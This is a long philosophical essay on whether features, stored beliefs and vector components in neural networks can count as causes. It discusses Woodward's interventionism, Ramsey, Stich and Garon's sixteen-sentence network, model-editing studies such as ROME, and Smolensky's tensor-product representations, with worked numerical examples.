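The philosophers Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober objected to the rule that an explanation should ignore every distinction that makes no difference. Blanchard (2020) reports their example in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*. Suppose Y is 6 when X is 3 and also when X is 22. If X was 3, the rule implies that "because X was 3 or 22" explains Y's value better than "because X was 3", which is implausible.

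Woodward accepted the point and dropped that part of his condition. He now favours explanations that represent the pattern of dependence more fully, and no longer ranks "red" above the complete colour chart. Blanchard isn't sure the example justifies so large a change. If it does, "Texas" loses its advantage over a complete table showing which activation patterns lead to which answers. In practice nobody has such a table, so the feature claim would still be useful as a summary of part of it.

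The example also suggests that values shouldn't be grouped merely because they have the same effect. Shades of red resemble one another, while 3 and 22 have nothing obvious in common. Franklin-Hall argues that interventionism cannot distinguish these two kinds of grouping, because anything with two values counts as a variable under it.

If a variable has just two values, scarlet and cyan, changing one to the other stops the pecking, and each value goes with exactly one outcome. "Scarlet as opposed to cyan" therefore satisfies Woodward's original condition just as well as "red" does. We could rule it out for omitting the other colours by requiring an explanation to cover every way in which the effect could come about, but then "red" would be too narrow as well. If Sophie would also peck when someone offered her food, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her cerebellum, the best explanation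 of her pecking would be that the target was red or she received food or a tickle or a shock. Similarly, an ecologist couldn't explain a shortage of rabbits by a boom in foxes, but would have to say that there was a boom in foxes, or a flood, or an outbreak of rabbit influenza, and so on.

Stability favors "red" over the long list only if the list leaves out background conditions. Red targets work only in adequate light, and food may work only if air carries its smell. The list needs the conditions of all its members, so it is less stable than "red" alone. Franklin-Hall responds by writing the conditions into the variable, which becomes "red and well lit, or food and moving air", and so on. The new variable is as stable as a law of physics, but we learn almost nothing from it about what made Sophie peck.

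Blanchard replies that the long list leaves out something that "red" includes. The "red" explanation implies that changing the colour alone would have prevented the pecking. The list doesn't imply this, because it is compatible with Sophie having responded to a tickle. Changing the colour also isn't an intervention on the list, which would require controlling the food and the tickling too. By contrast, "red" includes all the information in "scarlet as opposed to cyan", and more. An interventionist can therefore prefer "red" to "scarlet" without having to prefer the list to "red".

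This seems to answer the charge that interventionism always favours the broadest explanation, but it doesn't explain where the candidate variables should come from. Franklin-Hall considers restricting them to natural properties, but worries that philosophers would simply copy these from existing science. She also discusses Campbell's proposal to prefer variables that people can currently manipulate. Her own view, set out in *The Causal Economy Approach to Scientific Explanation*, is that a good explanation cites factors that are abstract but do a lot to make the event stable.

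The problem is worse for networks than for pigeons. A layer's activation space has infinitely many directions, and there are even more ways to group activation patterns. One such group contains every pattern that leads to "Austin". Whether a pattern belongs to this group completely determines whether the network answers "Austin", but doesn't explain why it does. Requiring us to identify the representation of Texas independently of the answer rules out this group but leaves many others. Campbell's proposal helps very little, because an experimenter can manipulate all these variables by setting the units to any values.

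### Holding the realiser fixed

Another objection is that no proper intervention on the representation of Texas seems possible. To test whether that representation caused the answer, an experimenter should change it while holding the other causes fixed. The exact activation pattern is one of those causes, but it realises the representation, so nobody can remove the representation and leave the pattern unchanged.

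The usual reply is that a test has to hold fixed only what can vary independently. In Franklin-Hall's example of a car crash, the driver was angry and the road was wet. Any combination of mood and road is possible, so a test of the anger should hold the road's condition fixed. Suppose the car crashed at 50 mph, and would have crashed at any speed above 30. A test of whether going over 30 mph caused the crash need not hold the speed at 50, because a car can't go 50 without going over 30. List and Menzies say much the same about rival causes. If two members of a firing squad shoot, one can ask whether the victim would have died if only one had fired, but there is no comparable question about an intention and the neural state that realises it.

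A critic might answer that the feature has then never been shown to contribute anything beyond its realiser. This is true, and Jackson and Pettit would accept it. But an experimenter can run the opposite test by changing the realiser while keeping the feature, as in the earlier replacement of (3, 1) with (2, 2).

The reply applies only to a feature's own realiser, which an experimenter doesn't have to hold fixed. If the Texas pattern also carries the idea of a hot climate, a test of Texas does have to hold the climate fixed, since there are hot places outside Texas. In the triangle of three features, one reading couldn't be changed while the other two were held fixed, because the three always sum to zero. The experimenter still has to account for the other features, unlike in the case of the car's speed, because the sum constrains only the readings, and the input can contain A, B and C in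 any combination. Someone who changed B's reading without accounting for A's would risk crediting B with an effect that A produced.

### Applying the account to Texas

Claims about features should specify a contrast for the cause as well as for the effect. "Because it represented Texas" could mean Texas instead of California, or Texas instead of no state at all. Lindsey and colleagues' swap tested the first contrast. Deleting the activity for Texas without replacing it would test the second, and the model might then give a quite different answer.

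The swap also shows that "because it represented some US state" is too broad, since California is a US state too and it led to "Sacramento". But "Texas" may be too broad as well. The pattern that Dallas evokes might lead to "Austin" while the pattern that Houston evokes does not. To find out, an experimenter would have to insert Texas patterns from several other prompts into the Dallas sentence. If they all produced "Austin", the exact pattern would be too narrow a description of the cause, just as "scarlet" was.

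A feature claim can also be too coarse for the effect it is meant to explain. According to the Brains Blog's *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, proportionality counts against coarse descriptions that lose information about the effect. The strength of the Texas representation, as well as its presence, probably matters to why the model gave "Austin" a probability of 90% and not 60%. The same essay notes that Woodward says much less about systems governed partly by chance. Language models often sample words at random from the probabilities they compute, but researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by treating the probabilities as the effect.

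Finally, anyone making a feature claim should state the range of prompts over which it holds. A causal claim has no minimum range. If the swap worked on the Dallas sentence but failed whenever someone reworded the sentence, Texas would still be a cause of that one answer in Woodward's sense, but it would be a poor basis for predicting how the model answers questions about capitals.

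## The network of sixteen sentences: whether distributed storage rules out beliefs as causes

The claim about Texas assumes that a network can use one of the facts it stores without using the rest. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, denied that this makes sense for a large class of networks. They argued that if human memory works like these networks, then there are no beliefs, just as there turned out to be no phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off.

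The thesis is conditional. Ramsey and colleagues did not claim that memory works this way, and they expected opponents of neural-network psychology, such as Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, to accept the conditional and treat it as another reason to reject the networks.

A better theory often keeps the entities the old one described. Copernicus corrected Ptolemy's account of the planets without denying that planets exist, and physicists identified temperature with the average energy of molecules instead of discarding it. Ramsey and colleagues know of no general rule that separates these cases from that of phlogiston, which chemists abandoned. They suggest looking in the new theory for something the old entities could be identified with, and they admit that this is a judgement call. The argument therefore depends on whether a network contains anything that could be a belief.

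### What common sense asks of a belief

Ramsey and colleagues use the term "propositional modularity" for three properties that they think common sense attributes to beliefs. On this view, beliefs are semantically interpretable, meaning that each has a content, and causally active, meaning that they help to produce other beliefs and behaviour. They are also functionally discrete, meaning that a person can gain or lose them one at a time, and that a belief can affect one train of thought without affecting another. As evidence that common sense treats beliefs as discrete, Ramsey and colleagues cite remarks such as that Henry, on waking from a nap, may have forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

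Their main example is Inspector Clouseau, the film detective. The butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed for the season and the train is out of service. Either belief would be enough for him to conclude that the butler is lying. On the common-sense view, he may have used only one of them on this occasion, and there is a fact about which one it was.

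Desires work the same way. Alice goes to her office because she wants to talk to her research assistant. She also wants to send some e-mail, and that desire might have led her to go if she had lacked the first, but it didn't cause her to go this time.

Older models of memory fit this picture easily. In the semantic networks of Collins and Quillian, each remembered sentence has its own node, linked to the concepts in it. A modeller can delete one node without changing the others, or check whether a search for an answer reached the node for "cats have paws".

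### Two networks that store sentences

Ramsey and colleagues built a network with 16 input units, one output unit and four hidden units between them. Each input was a coded sentence, and an output near 1 meant "true" and near 0 meant "false". They trained the network on sixteen sentences with backpropagation, which repeatedly adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the error. They stopped when the output was above 0.9 for each of the ten true sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", and below 0.1 for each of the six false ones, such as "Fish have legs". If every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, training adjusted 68 weights and 5 biases.

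They then trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The two sets of weights differed in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the extra sentence.

Their first argument is that any answer draws on many weights, biases and hidden units, each of which helps to store many sentences. No separate part of the network stores "Cats have paws", so it "simply makes no sense" to ask whether that sentence played a role when the network answered a question about dogs. If Clouseau's memory were like this, there would be no fact about whether he used his beliefs about the hotel or his beliefs about the train.

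Their other argument concerns projectability. A predicate is projectable if it is fit for general laws, so that finding it true of some cases is evidence about others. "Made of copper" is projectable, since one copper wire that conducts electricity is evidence that the next one will, but "made of copper or born on a Tuesday" is not. People ordinarily treat "believes that dogs have fur" as projectable. But both networks store the information that dogs have fur, and so would endless others trained on slightly longer or shorter lists. Ramsey and colleagues say that these networks share no projectable property that can be stated in terms of units and weights.

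Both arguments apply only to neural networks that meet three conditions. The hidden units must have no obvious individual meanings, the storage must be widely distributed, and the modeller must offer the network as an account of thinking itself. If the network only showed how a brain implements a system of discrete beliefs, it would not rule those beliefs out.

### What the first network may have learned

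The sentence codes deserve a closer look than they usually get. Eight inputs code the subject and eight the predicate. In all of the first network's sentences, the ones in the predicate code come in pairs:

| Predicate | Code | Pairs of ones |
|---|---|---|
| scales | 00 11 00 00 | 1 |
| fins | 00 00 11 00 | 1 |
| gills | 00 00 00 11 | 1 |
| fur | 00 00 11 11 | 2 |
| paws | 00 11 00 11 | 2 |
| legs | 00 11 11 00 | 2 |
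| fleas | 00 11 11 11 | 3 |
| eggs (second network only) | 11 00 10 00 | 1, plus a single one |

One rule gives the right answer for all sixteen sentences. If the subject is a fish, the sentence is true when the predicate has one pair of ones. If the subject is a dog or a cat, it is true when the predicate has two or three pairs. Two hidden units would be enough to compute this rule.

Ramsey and colleagues also tested the network on two sentences left out of its training, and it answered correctly that cats have legs and that cats don't have scales. The rule gives these answers too. The researchers mention the result to show that such networks can generalise, but it raises a doubt about the example. If the network learned something like the rule, it stores "Cats have paws" in no stronger sense than "Cats have legs", which was not in its training. It would work out both answers, as a person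 can work out that 7,412 is even without having stored that fact. Asking whether the sentence about paws was active would then be a mistake, however widely the information was spread across the weights.

The added sentence, "Fish have eggs", is also odd because it switches on the first two predicate inputs, which are off in all the other sentences. The eight weights leading from those inputs therefore don't affect the first sixteen answers. One could adjust only these weights in the first network until "Fish have eggs" produced the same hidden values as "Fish have gills". The network would then answer "true" to the added sentence, and its other sixteen answers would stay the same. Restoring the eight weights would remove the sentence again.

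This shows that the design allows us to add or remove a single sentence. It doesn't show that the second network stored the sentence separately, because training didn't produce that network in this way. A critic could fairly reply that the eight weights are a discrete part, since they serve only one sentence.

### Hidden encodings, passing patterns and dispositions

Ramsey and colleagues consider whether their networks might contain an unnoticed discrete encoding. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses, so a casual look at the memory wouldn't reveal where the sentence is, but someone who knew the system could erase that sentence and no other. Ramsey and colleagues concede that they can't rule out something similar in a network, and that finding it would seriously undermine their argument. They leave it to critics to show that such an encoding is likely.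 Researchers have since searched for hidden encodings by learning large dictionaries of directions from a model's activity.

On a more specific proposal, the belief that dogs have fur is the activation pattern that the sentence "Dogs have fur" produces. In the first network, the four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and no other sentence produces exactly those values. Ramsey and colleagues answer that people keep their beliefs even when they aren't thinking about them. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, without thinking about it until now. A network has at most one activation pattern at a time, so its patterns can't be the thousands of beliefs that a person holds at once.

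The belief could instead be the network's disposition to produce the pattern when it receives the sentence. The network keeps this disposition whatever its units are doing, just as a sugar lump is soluble even when dry. Ramsey and colleagues accept that dispositions last long enough to be beliefs but say they are not separate enough, because the same weights underlie all of them. It is unclear what it would mean for the disposition about the hotel to be active while the one about the train is not.

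Their complaint about patterns doesn't apply to claims about features, which concern a network's activity while it answers. For beliefs, it is natural to combine the two proposals, so that the disposition is the lasting belief and the pattern is that belief in use. Egan (1995) defends this distinction in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*. She points out that theories with discrete symbols also need it, because they can't give every standing belief its own symbol, and that they haven't explained how a belief without a symbol comes to play a part in thinking.

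### Shared weights with separate effects

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, trace the argument to the principle that if the units and connections that encode one representation are active, then so is every other representation they encode. They offered a counterexample, which Egan describes as a very simple distributed network in which one can delete or add a single representation. William Ramsey replied that the causally discrete features of their model were not truly distributed. The same reply can fairly be made to the eight weights for "Fish have eggs".

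The philosopher Daniel Haybron argued that if there is a difficulty in explaining a network's behaviour by particular stored information, it comes from superposition and not from distribution. This must be right, because if each of Clouseau's beliefs were spread over several units that served nothing else, one belief could still be active while another was idle. The difficulty arises only when the same weights store both beliefs.

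Haybron also held that superposition doesn't defeat such explanations, and a case with two weights supports him. Let an output unit add up two inputs after multiplying them by weights of 2 and 1. Code sentence P as (1, 1) and sentence Q as (1, −1). P then gives an output of 3 and Q an output of 1. Both weights serve both sentences, so the storage is as superposed as it could be. But the weights are also a sum of two shares:

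| Share of the weights | Output for P | Output for Q |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 3 | 0 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 1 |
| Total: (2, 1) | 3 | 1 |

Subtracting the second share removes what the unit stores about Q. This changes both weights, but the response to P stays at exactly 3, because when P comes in, the share that stores Q passes 0.5 along one connection and −0.5 along the other, and these cancel. Both weights affect the response to P, but what the unit stores about Q contributes nothing to it. The principle that Forster and Saidel attacked is therefore false, and Ramsey's reply to their network doesn't apply here, since neither weight is dedicated to a single sentence.

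The shares separate completely because the two codes are at right angles and the unit only adds. The codes in the network of sixteen sentences overlap heavily. "Dogs have fur" and "Cats have fur" each contain eight ones, six of them in the same places. If a single adding unit stored both sentences, the same kind of subtraction would reduce its response to "Cats have fur" by three quarters as much as its response to "Dogs have fur". Hidden layers can make such codes more or less similar, so the real figure depends on training.

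Overlap also helps a network, because what the network learns about dogs can carry over to cats. Functional discreteness therefore comes in degrees, and a network may do better with less of it. People's beliefs also seem to be only partly discrete. Egan notes that if Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something, so even the common-sense view can't quite be that beliefs come and go one at a time.

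### Which belief Clouseau used

Showing that shared weights can have separate effects does not explain what would make it true that Clouseau used his belief about the hotel. In *Causation in the Philosophy of Mind* (1990), Jackson and Pettit answer this question with program explanation. One state of Clouseau's brain might realise both his belief about the hotel and his belief that kangaroos are marsupials, much as the same electrons made the aluminium ladder both conductive and opaque. Most other states that included the hotel belief would also have led him to suspect the butler, but states that included the kangaroo belief without the hotel or train beliefs would not.

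This rules out the belief about kangaroos but not the belief about the train. States that include the belief about the train generally lead to the same conclusion, so the two beliefs do equally well on this test. If a single undivided state realises both beliefs and produced the conclusion, the requirement of actual production doesn't separate them either. Program explanation can separate relevant contents from irrelevant ones, but it can't distinguish between two contents that would each have been enough for the conclusion unless we know more about how the conclusion was reached.

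Activation patterns can give two beliefs separate causal roles even when neither belief has its own unit. Suppose two units can take negative values, and their sum represents "the hotel is closed" while their difference represents "the train is out of service". The rest of the network outputs "the butler is lying" if either the sum or the difference is above 1.

| Values of the two units | Sum (hotel) | Difference (train) | What led to the conclusion |
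|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | the hotel |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | the train |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | both |

In every row, the network has the same weights and its first unit is active. The two contents share all their units, but there is still a fact about which one led to the conclusion.

Removing the hotel is not always enough to test for that fact. It works in the first row, where lowering both units by 1 removes the hotel, leaves the train's measurement at 0, and makes the conclusion disappear. But a network may be like Alice, whose desire to send e-mail would have taken over if her first reason had been missing. If an experimenter removes the hotel from such a network, a later layer may use the train to reach the same conclusion, and the experimenter would wrongly decide that the hotel had not caused the conclusion. To avoid this, the experimenter has to remove the hotel while holding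 the train at the value it actually had, in the later layers too.

None of this is possible in the network of sixteen sentences, because it makes no inferences. It receives one sentence, forms one hidden pattern and answers. It never uses the pattern for one sentence to reach a verdict about another, so nothing in it corresponds to Clouseau's using his belief about the hotel. Ramsey and colleagues were right that the question has no clear meaning there, but it can have one in a network with intermediate steps. In Lindsey and colleagues' experiment, a representation of Texas arose between Dallas and Austin, and the researchers could replace it.

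### Whether common sense needs discrete states

Egan instead denies that common sense requires beliefs to be discrete parts of anything. She accepts something close to propositional modularity, but only as a description of beliefs at their own level. Ramsey and colleagues infer that because the network has no separate structure for a sentence, the representation of that sentence can't play a causal role. Egan replies that this follows only if a cause must have a discrete structure underneath it, and that they give no argument for this assumption.

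She thinks beliefs could still be causes even if a theory of networks never mentioned the states that realise them. She compares them to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which geneticists say causes the disease and which has a distinct role in their theory. She nevertheless expects the chemical structure that realises the gene to be an arbitrary complex in biochemical terms. The example is unfortunate, because biochemists had known for decades that the disease comes from a single changed amino acid in haemoglobin, which is about as discrete as a realiser could be. A rise in interest rates would be a better analogy, because it has effects of its own although no single kind of physical event realises it.

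Egan also notes that by the age of six or seven, children can explain what others do by what they believe and want, though there is no evidence that they have any view about how those states are built. Adults with very different ideas about the mind agree on who believes what. She concludes that common sense is committed to inner states with contents and effects, but not to any account of their construction. She counts Jackson and Pettit among the earlier defenders of such a view. Their *In Defence of Folk Psychology* (1990), directed against the philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland, argued that beliefs are beliefs because of the roles they play.

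On Egan's account, common sense could still turn out to be wrong. If Martians controlled a body by radio, its movements would not come from its own beliefs, however sensible its behaviour looked. This separates her view from behaviourism. But she shows only that a lack of discrete parts doesn't by itself contradict common sense. If Clouseau's beliefs about the hotel and the train are both inner causes at their own level, something must still determine which of them caused his action. Egan's suggestion that the current pattern of hidden activity may explain the beliefs in use points towards an answer more than her account of common sense does.

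Andy Clark, in *Beyond Eliminativism* (1989), had already argued that a good higher-level description may group together mechanisms that differ physically. On his view, a vocabulary is legitimate if its groupings are interesting and useful for some kind of explanation, even if its terms pick out no discrete states of the individual system. This bears on the argument about projectability, because two networks that store "Dogs have fur" in different weights may belong together for a psychologist even if they look unrelated to an engineer.

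However, usefulness seems too weak a test. If all the networks have in common is that they output "true" for "Dogs have fur", then grouping them together explains no more than fragility does. The grouping has to predict something else, such as the networks' outputs for sentences about puppies.

This matters less for feature claims than it might seem, because the claim about Texas concerns one network. The patterns that carry Texas need to share something across prompts in that network, but not with the patterns in a different model.

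In his later book *Associative Engines*, Clark went further and denied that common sense is committed to beliefs and desires "being straightforwardly causally potent". He borrowed from Daniel Dennett the idea that something is a believer, whatever is inside it, if we can reliably and extensively predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. He added two conditions to exclude remote-controlled bodies and giant look-up tables. A being that grasps a concept must be able to judge that it has misapplied the concept before, and must sometimes have conscious experiences that involve the concept.

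Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, replied that his cat surely can't judge that it once misapplied a concept, but that plenty of people in his family would insist that it has beliefs. More generally, he complained that philosophers on every side, himself included, had been asserting what ordinary people think without the empirical work needed to show it. That complaint also applies to the 1990 argument, which depends on a claim about what common sense requires.

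Clark's later position avoids the Clouseau problem because, if beliefs aren't straightforwardly causes, we don't need to say which one caused the inference. But then "because he believed that the hotel was closed" no longer explains the inference in the way Ramsey and colleagues had asked about. Treating the claim about Texas the same way would save it, but it would no longer be a causal claim. Forster, Saidel and Haybron address the problem directly by arguing that particular stored information can have its own effects in a distributed network.

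### Editing a single fact

Henry can learn where the keys are from one remark. Some early critics objected that the network of sixteen sentences couldn't do anything similar without extensive retraining. This didn't trouble Ramsey and colleagues, because their conditional stands even if such networks are bad models of memory. Researchers can now use language models to test whether a large network can gain or lose one fact.

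In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where a model recalls a fact. They gave it a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added noise to its representation of the subject so that it no longer answered "Seattle", and then restored the original activity piece by piece. Restoring certain middle layers at the last word of the subject was the most effective way to recover the answer. They then changed the weights of one such layer so that the model would, for example, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

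Their method, called ROME, treats the layer as a table that returns a value for each key, where the key is a pattern standing for the subject. The simplest such edit works like the subtraction of sentence Q. If W is the table of weights and k is the key, then adding dkᵀ/(k·k) to W changes the value for k by exactly d. The value for another key k′ changes by d multiplied by (k′·k)/(k·k), which is zero if the keys are at right angles. ROME adjusts the edit for how keys typically overlap, so that the values for other keys change less. In the published tests, the model usually still produced the new fact when the prompt was reworded, and most facts about similar subjects were unchanged.

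This is good evidence that a network can gain something close to one fact without having a discrete part for it, but weaker evidence about where the original fact was. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared how strongly the restoration test pointed to a layer with how well editing that layer worked, and found almost no relation. Edits often succeeded in layers that the test had not picked out. An experimenter can evidently override a fact somewhere other than where the model normally retrieves it.

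In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) also tested edited models on ordinary question answering and found a success rate of 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier evaluations. One major reason for the gap was that the earlier tests fed the model the correct answer word by word, so an early mistake couldn't spoil the rest. When they edited the same model repeatedly, the methods failed badly within a thousand edits. Some damage of this kind is expected if facts are stored in superposition, because each edit can disturb every fact whose key overlaps with that of the edited fact, and small disturbances add up.

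## The cup of coffee: whether components of a vector can be causes

Subtracting a fact from a network's weights makes sense when the weights are a sum of contributions from different facts. Activation patterns can also be sums, so subtraction might isolate the part of a pattern that represents one thing. In a 1984 debate, Zenon Pylyshyn suggested finding a network's representation of coffee by subtracting its pattern for a cup without coffee from its pattern for a cup with coffee.

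A few years later, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky worked through the suggestion in *Proper treatment of connectionism* (1988). He imagined a network whose units stand for small features such as "hot liquid", "burnt odour" and "upright container with a handle". Subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee cancels the handle, which is in both. The remainder includes hot liquid, burnt odour and brown liquid touching porcelain. It represents coffee, but only as coffee appears in a cup.

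We could just as well start from a can of coffee or a coffee tree, and the remainder would be quite different. Smolensky lists features only for the cup. The other two columns below are illustrative and assume that the can holds dry ground coffee and the tree bears ripe fruit.

| Feature | Coffee in a cup | Coffee in a can | Coffee on a tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnt odour | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wet | 1 | 0 | 1 |
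| In many small pieces | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hot | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Touching metal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hanging from branches | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Any two columns in the table share a feature, but no feature is in all three. Smolensky calls this sort of likeness a family resemblance, and the lack of a common core makes the table an extreme case.

The coffee patterns can still have a common effect. Suppose a later unit adds up the first three features and subtracts 1, so that it outputs 1 in all three contexts. Smolensky holds that what the patterns have in common is responsible for their common effects, and this unit shows how that can be true without a shared feature. But wet gravel is also wet and in many small pieces, so the unit would output 1 for gravel too. "It represented coffee" could be a good explanation of the unit's activity in a network that never receives gravel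 as input, but not in one that sorts building materials.

How similar two patterns are overall matters less than how similar they are in what later units respond to. *Bee-ing There* (Tetzlaff 2006), a dissertation on honeybee navigation, cites experiments by Servan-Schreiber and colleagues on networks that learned to predict strings from a simple grammar. In small networks, strings with similar structures had similar patterns, but this became less true as the networks got larger. In the table, the patterns for coffee in a cup and coffee on a tree share only one active feature, yet the later unit responds to them identically.

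The feature "touching porcelain" raises a different problem, because it belongs to the combination of coffee and cup. Pylyshyn's subtraction assigns it to the coffee, but subtracting a pattern for spilled coffee instead would assign it to the cup. Smolensky accepts that such decompositions are only approximate. An experimenter who added the coffee remainder to the pattern for an empty can would also add "touching porcelain".

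### A calculation with roles and fillers

No rule in the table connects coffee in a cup with coffee in a can. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) proposed a scheme in which a rule determines how a representation changes with its context.

Smolensky's scheme gives different representations to sentences that put the same items in different roles. If a network represents "Jack loves Jill" by adding a pattern for Jack to a pattern for Jill, it gets the same sum for "Jill loves Jack". Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, points out that networks with one fixed unit per concept have this problem. Smolensky therefore gives a vector to each role as well as to each filler, the thing that occupies the role. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, which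 gives their tensor product. It then adds up the products for all the bindings.

Suppose the vectors for Jack and Jill are (1, 2) and (3, 1), and the vectors for the roles of lover and loved are (1, 1) and (1, −1). This example omits the verb.

| Content | Calculation | Pattern in four units |
|---|---|---|
| Jack as lover | 1 × (1, 1), then 2 × (1, 1) | (1, 1, 2, 2) |
| Jill as loved | 3 × (1, −1), then 1 × (1, −1) | (3, −3, 1, −1) |
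| Jack loves Jill | the sum of the two | (4, −2, 3, 1) |

"Jill loves Jack" has a different vector, (4, 2, 3, −1). To find the lover in (4, −2, 3, 1), a later layer can average the first two units and then the last two, which gives (1, 2), the vector for Jack. Half the difference within each pair gives (3, 1), the vector for Jill, who is loved. Recovery is exact as long as no role's vector is a weighted sum of the others, which requires at least as many role units as roles.

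As the loved one, Jack would contribute (1, −1, 2, −2), which is at right angles to his pattern as lover. A probe that measured Jack along the first pattern would read zero on the second, even though both are built from the same vector (1, 2). Chalmers considers this kind of change essential. A network can represent who loves whom because its pattern for Jack changes with his role.

### The argument from missing tokens

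Smolensky's scheme began as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They argued that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones, so that anyone who can think that Jack loves Jill can also think that Jill loves Jack. They took this as evidence that minds use representations structured like sentences.

Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, highlights their view that whenever a complex representation occurs, its parts occur too. One can't write "Jack loves Jill" without writing "Jack". Philosophers call each occurrence a token. The pattern (4, −2, 3, 1) contains no token of Jack, since no pair of units holds (1, 2) and the four units together don't hold (1, 1, 2, 2).

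Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin made this the basis of their reply to Smolensky in 1990. Tetzlaff defends the reply, which one can set out in five steps:

1. A representation can cause something on a given occasion only if a token of it is present.
2. A sentence brings tokens of its parts with it, so the parts can be causes.
3. A sum vector can be present without any tokens of its components.
4. When the network processes the sum, components without tokens therefore cause nothing.
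5. An explanation that cites those components is therefore not a causal explanation.

The last step assumes that causal explanations can cite only causes that produce their effects. Jackson and Pettit's account of program explanation rejects that assumption. The first step also needs a closer look. Tetzlaff explains Fodor and McLaughlin's principle as the claim that counterfactual causes can't have actual effects. This principle is surely right, and it applies to (1, 1, 2, 2), which the units would have held only in other circumstances.

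This objection doesn't apply to Jack's being the lover, understood as a property of the pattern that is present. The first two units do average 1 and the last two average 2, and these averages are as real as the average height of a sloping shelf. A defender of component explanations can drop the claim that an absent vector is a cause and appeal to this property instead.

### A network that exchanges the roles

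Tetzlaff discusses a network that exchanges two parts of a structure in one step, without extracting either part first. With the vectors above, the network only has to reverse the signs of the second and fourth units. This turns (4, −2, 3, 1) into (4, 2, 3, −1), so "Jack loves Jill" becomes "Jill loves Jack". The network never holds a separate pattern for either person.

If Bill, whose vector is (0, 5), replaces Jack, the input becomes (3, −3, 6, 4). All four units have changed, but half the difference within each pair is still (3, 1), so Jill is still the loved one. The network outputs (3, 3, 6, −4), the pattern for "Jill loves Bill". An experimenter can therefore change the lover while holding the loved one fixed, and the output changes accordingly.

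The philosopher Matthews argued that vector components count as causes even by Fodor's own standard. As Tetzlaff describes that standard, a property is efficacious if a causal law makes its occurrence sufficient, in suitable conditions, for a specific kind of effect. Tetzlaff replies that Smolensky's explanations rest on mathematical relations and do not require a component without a token to be sufficient for anything.

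The exchange of roles looks like a counterexample. Given the network's weights, every input with Jack as lover leads to an output with Jack as loved, whoever the other person is. Mathematics determines which patterns have Jack as lover, but the connections cause one pattern to turn into another, and cutting them would change the output without changing the mathematics.

Jackson and Pettit's stricter test gives a different result. Jack's being the lover adds nothing to what the four values do, so it isn't efficacious relative to those values. But a token of the word "Jack" in an ordinary computer also fails this test, relative to the electrical charges that realise it, so being a separate token isn't enough for efficacy on the strict reading. Programming doesn't require a separate token either, only that the property be present in the pattern. The lover's being Jack ensures that the units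 hold one of many possible sets of values, and in this network all of those sets put Jack in the role of loved.

Separate tokens may still be needed to explain why a system that can have one thought must be able to have related ones, which was Fodor and McLaughlin's main concern. Guarini quotes their complaint that Smolensky could equally wire a network to represent one thought if and only if it could represent *The Last of the Mohicans*. He replies that a network built on tensor products does guarantee the link between related thoughts, because the same multiplication and addition work for any filler in any role. Whichever side is right, a claim about why a network gave a particular answer doesn't depend on such a guarantee.

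According to Guarini, they also accepted that psychological explanations could be legitimate even if nobody could reduce them to operations on units, a concession that helps feature claims. So their objection to Smolensky's components was not simply that the units allow a more exact account.

### Chords and forces

Smolensky suggested that vector components might resemble the notes in a chord. The notes' sound waves combine into one complex wave, but each note has its own effects and a listener can pick it out. Tetzlaff rejects the comparison because the separate waves are present in the air, where they pass through one another unchanged, while the components of a vector need never be present.

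This contrast seems too sharp. Air pressure at the eardrum has only one value at a time, and a single loudspeaker can produce a chord with one movement. We treat the notes as separate because the response to their sum is the sum of the responses to each. A layer that only multiplies and adds responds to the components of a vector in the same way. Tetzlaff warns that if components count as present in this sense, the network merely implements a system of sentence-like representations. That would have been a defeat for Smolensky, who wanted an alternative to such systems, but it would make the components better candidates for causes.

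Physical forces are another example. Suppose a 10 kg crate rests on a ramp that slopes at 30 degrees. Gravity pulls it straight down with a force of about 98 newtons, which an engineer can split into 49 newtons down the ramp and 85 newtons into it. The 85 newtons limit how much friction the ramp can provide, and the crate slides if the 49 newtons exceed that limit. "The force down the ramp was greater than the friction could resist" is an ordinary causal explanation, even though that force is only a component of gravity's single pull.

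This decomposition is the useful one because the ramp blocks movement in one direction and allows it in another. Later layers might likewise make one decomposition of a vector the useful one, but the comparison fails in two respects. First, the ramp's two directions are at right angles, whereas feature directions often overlap, and ReLU can make the effect of one component depend on another, as in the triangle of three features. Second, a force down the ramp doesn't stand for anything, whereas the numbers (1, 1, 2, 2) relate to Jack only through how the network produces and uses them.

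### Too many ways to divide a vector

The pattern (4, −2, 3, 1) is the sum of the patterns for Jack as lover and Jill as loved. It is also the sum of (4, 0, 0, 0) and (0, −2, 3, 1), and of infinitely many other pairs. Anyone who explains an output by one component has to say why the pattern should be divided that way.

Fodor and McLaughlin raised this objection too. Guarini answers that sentences have the same problem, since one could cut "Jack loves Jill" into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". A computer cuts it at the spaces because its designers built it to do so, and the designers of a tensor-product network likewise know which roles and fillers they used. This is a fair answer for a designed network, but Claude's developers did not specify a set of role vectors for it.

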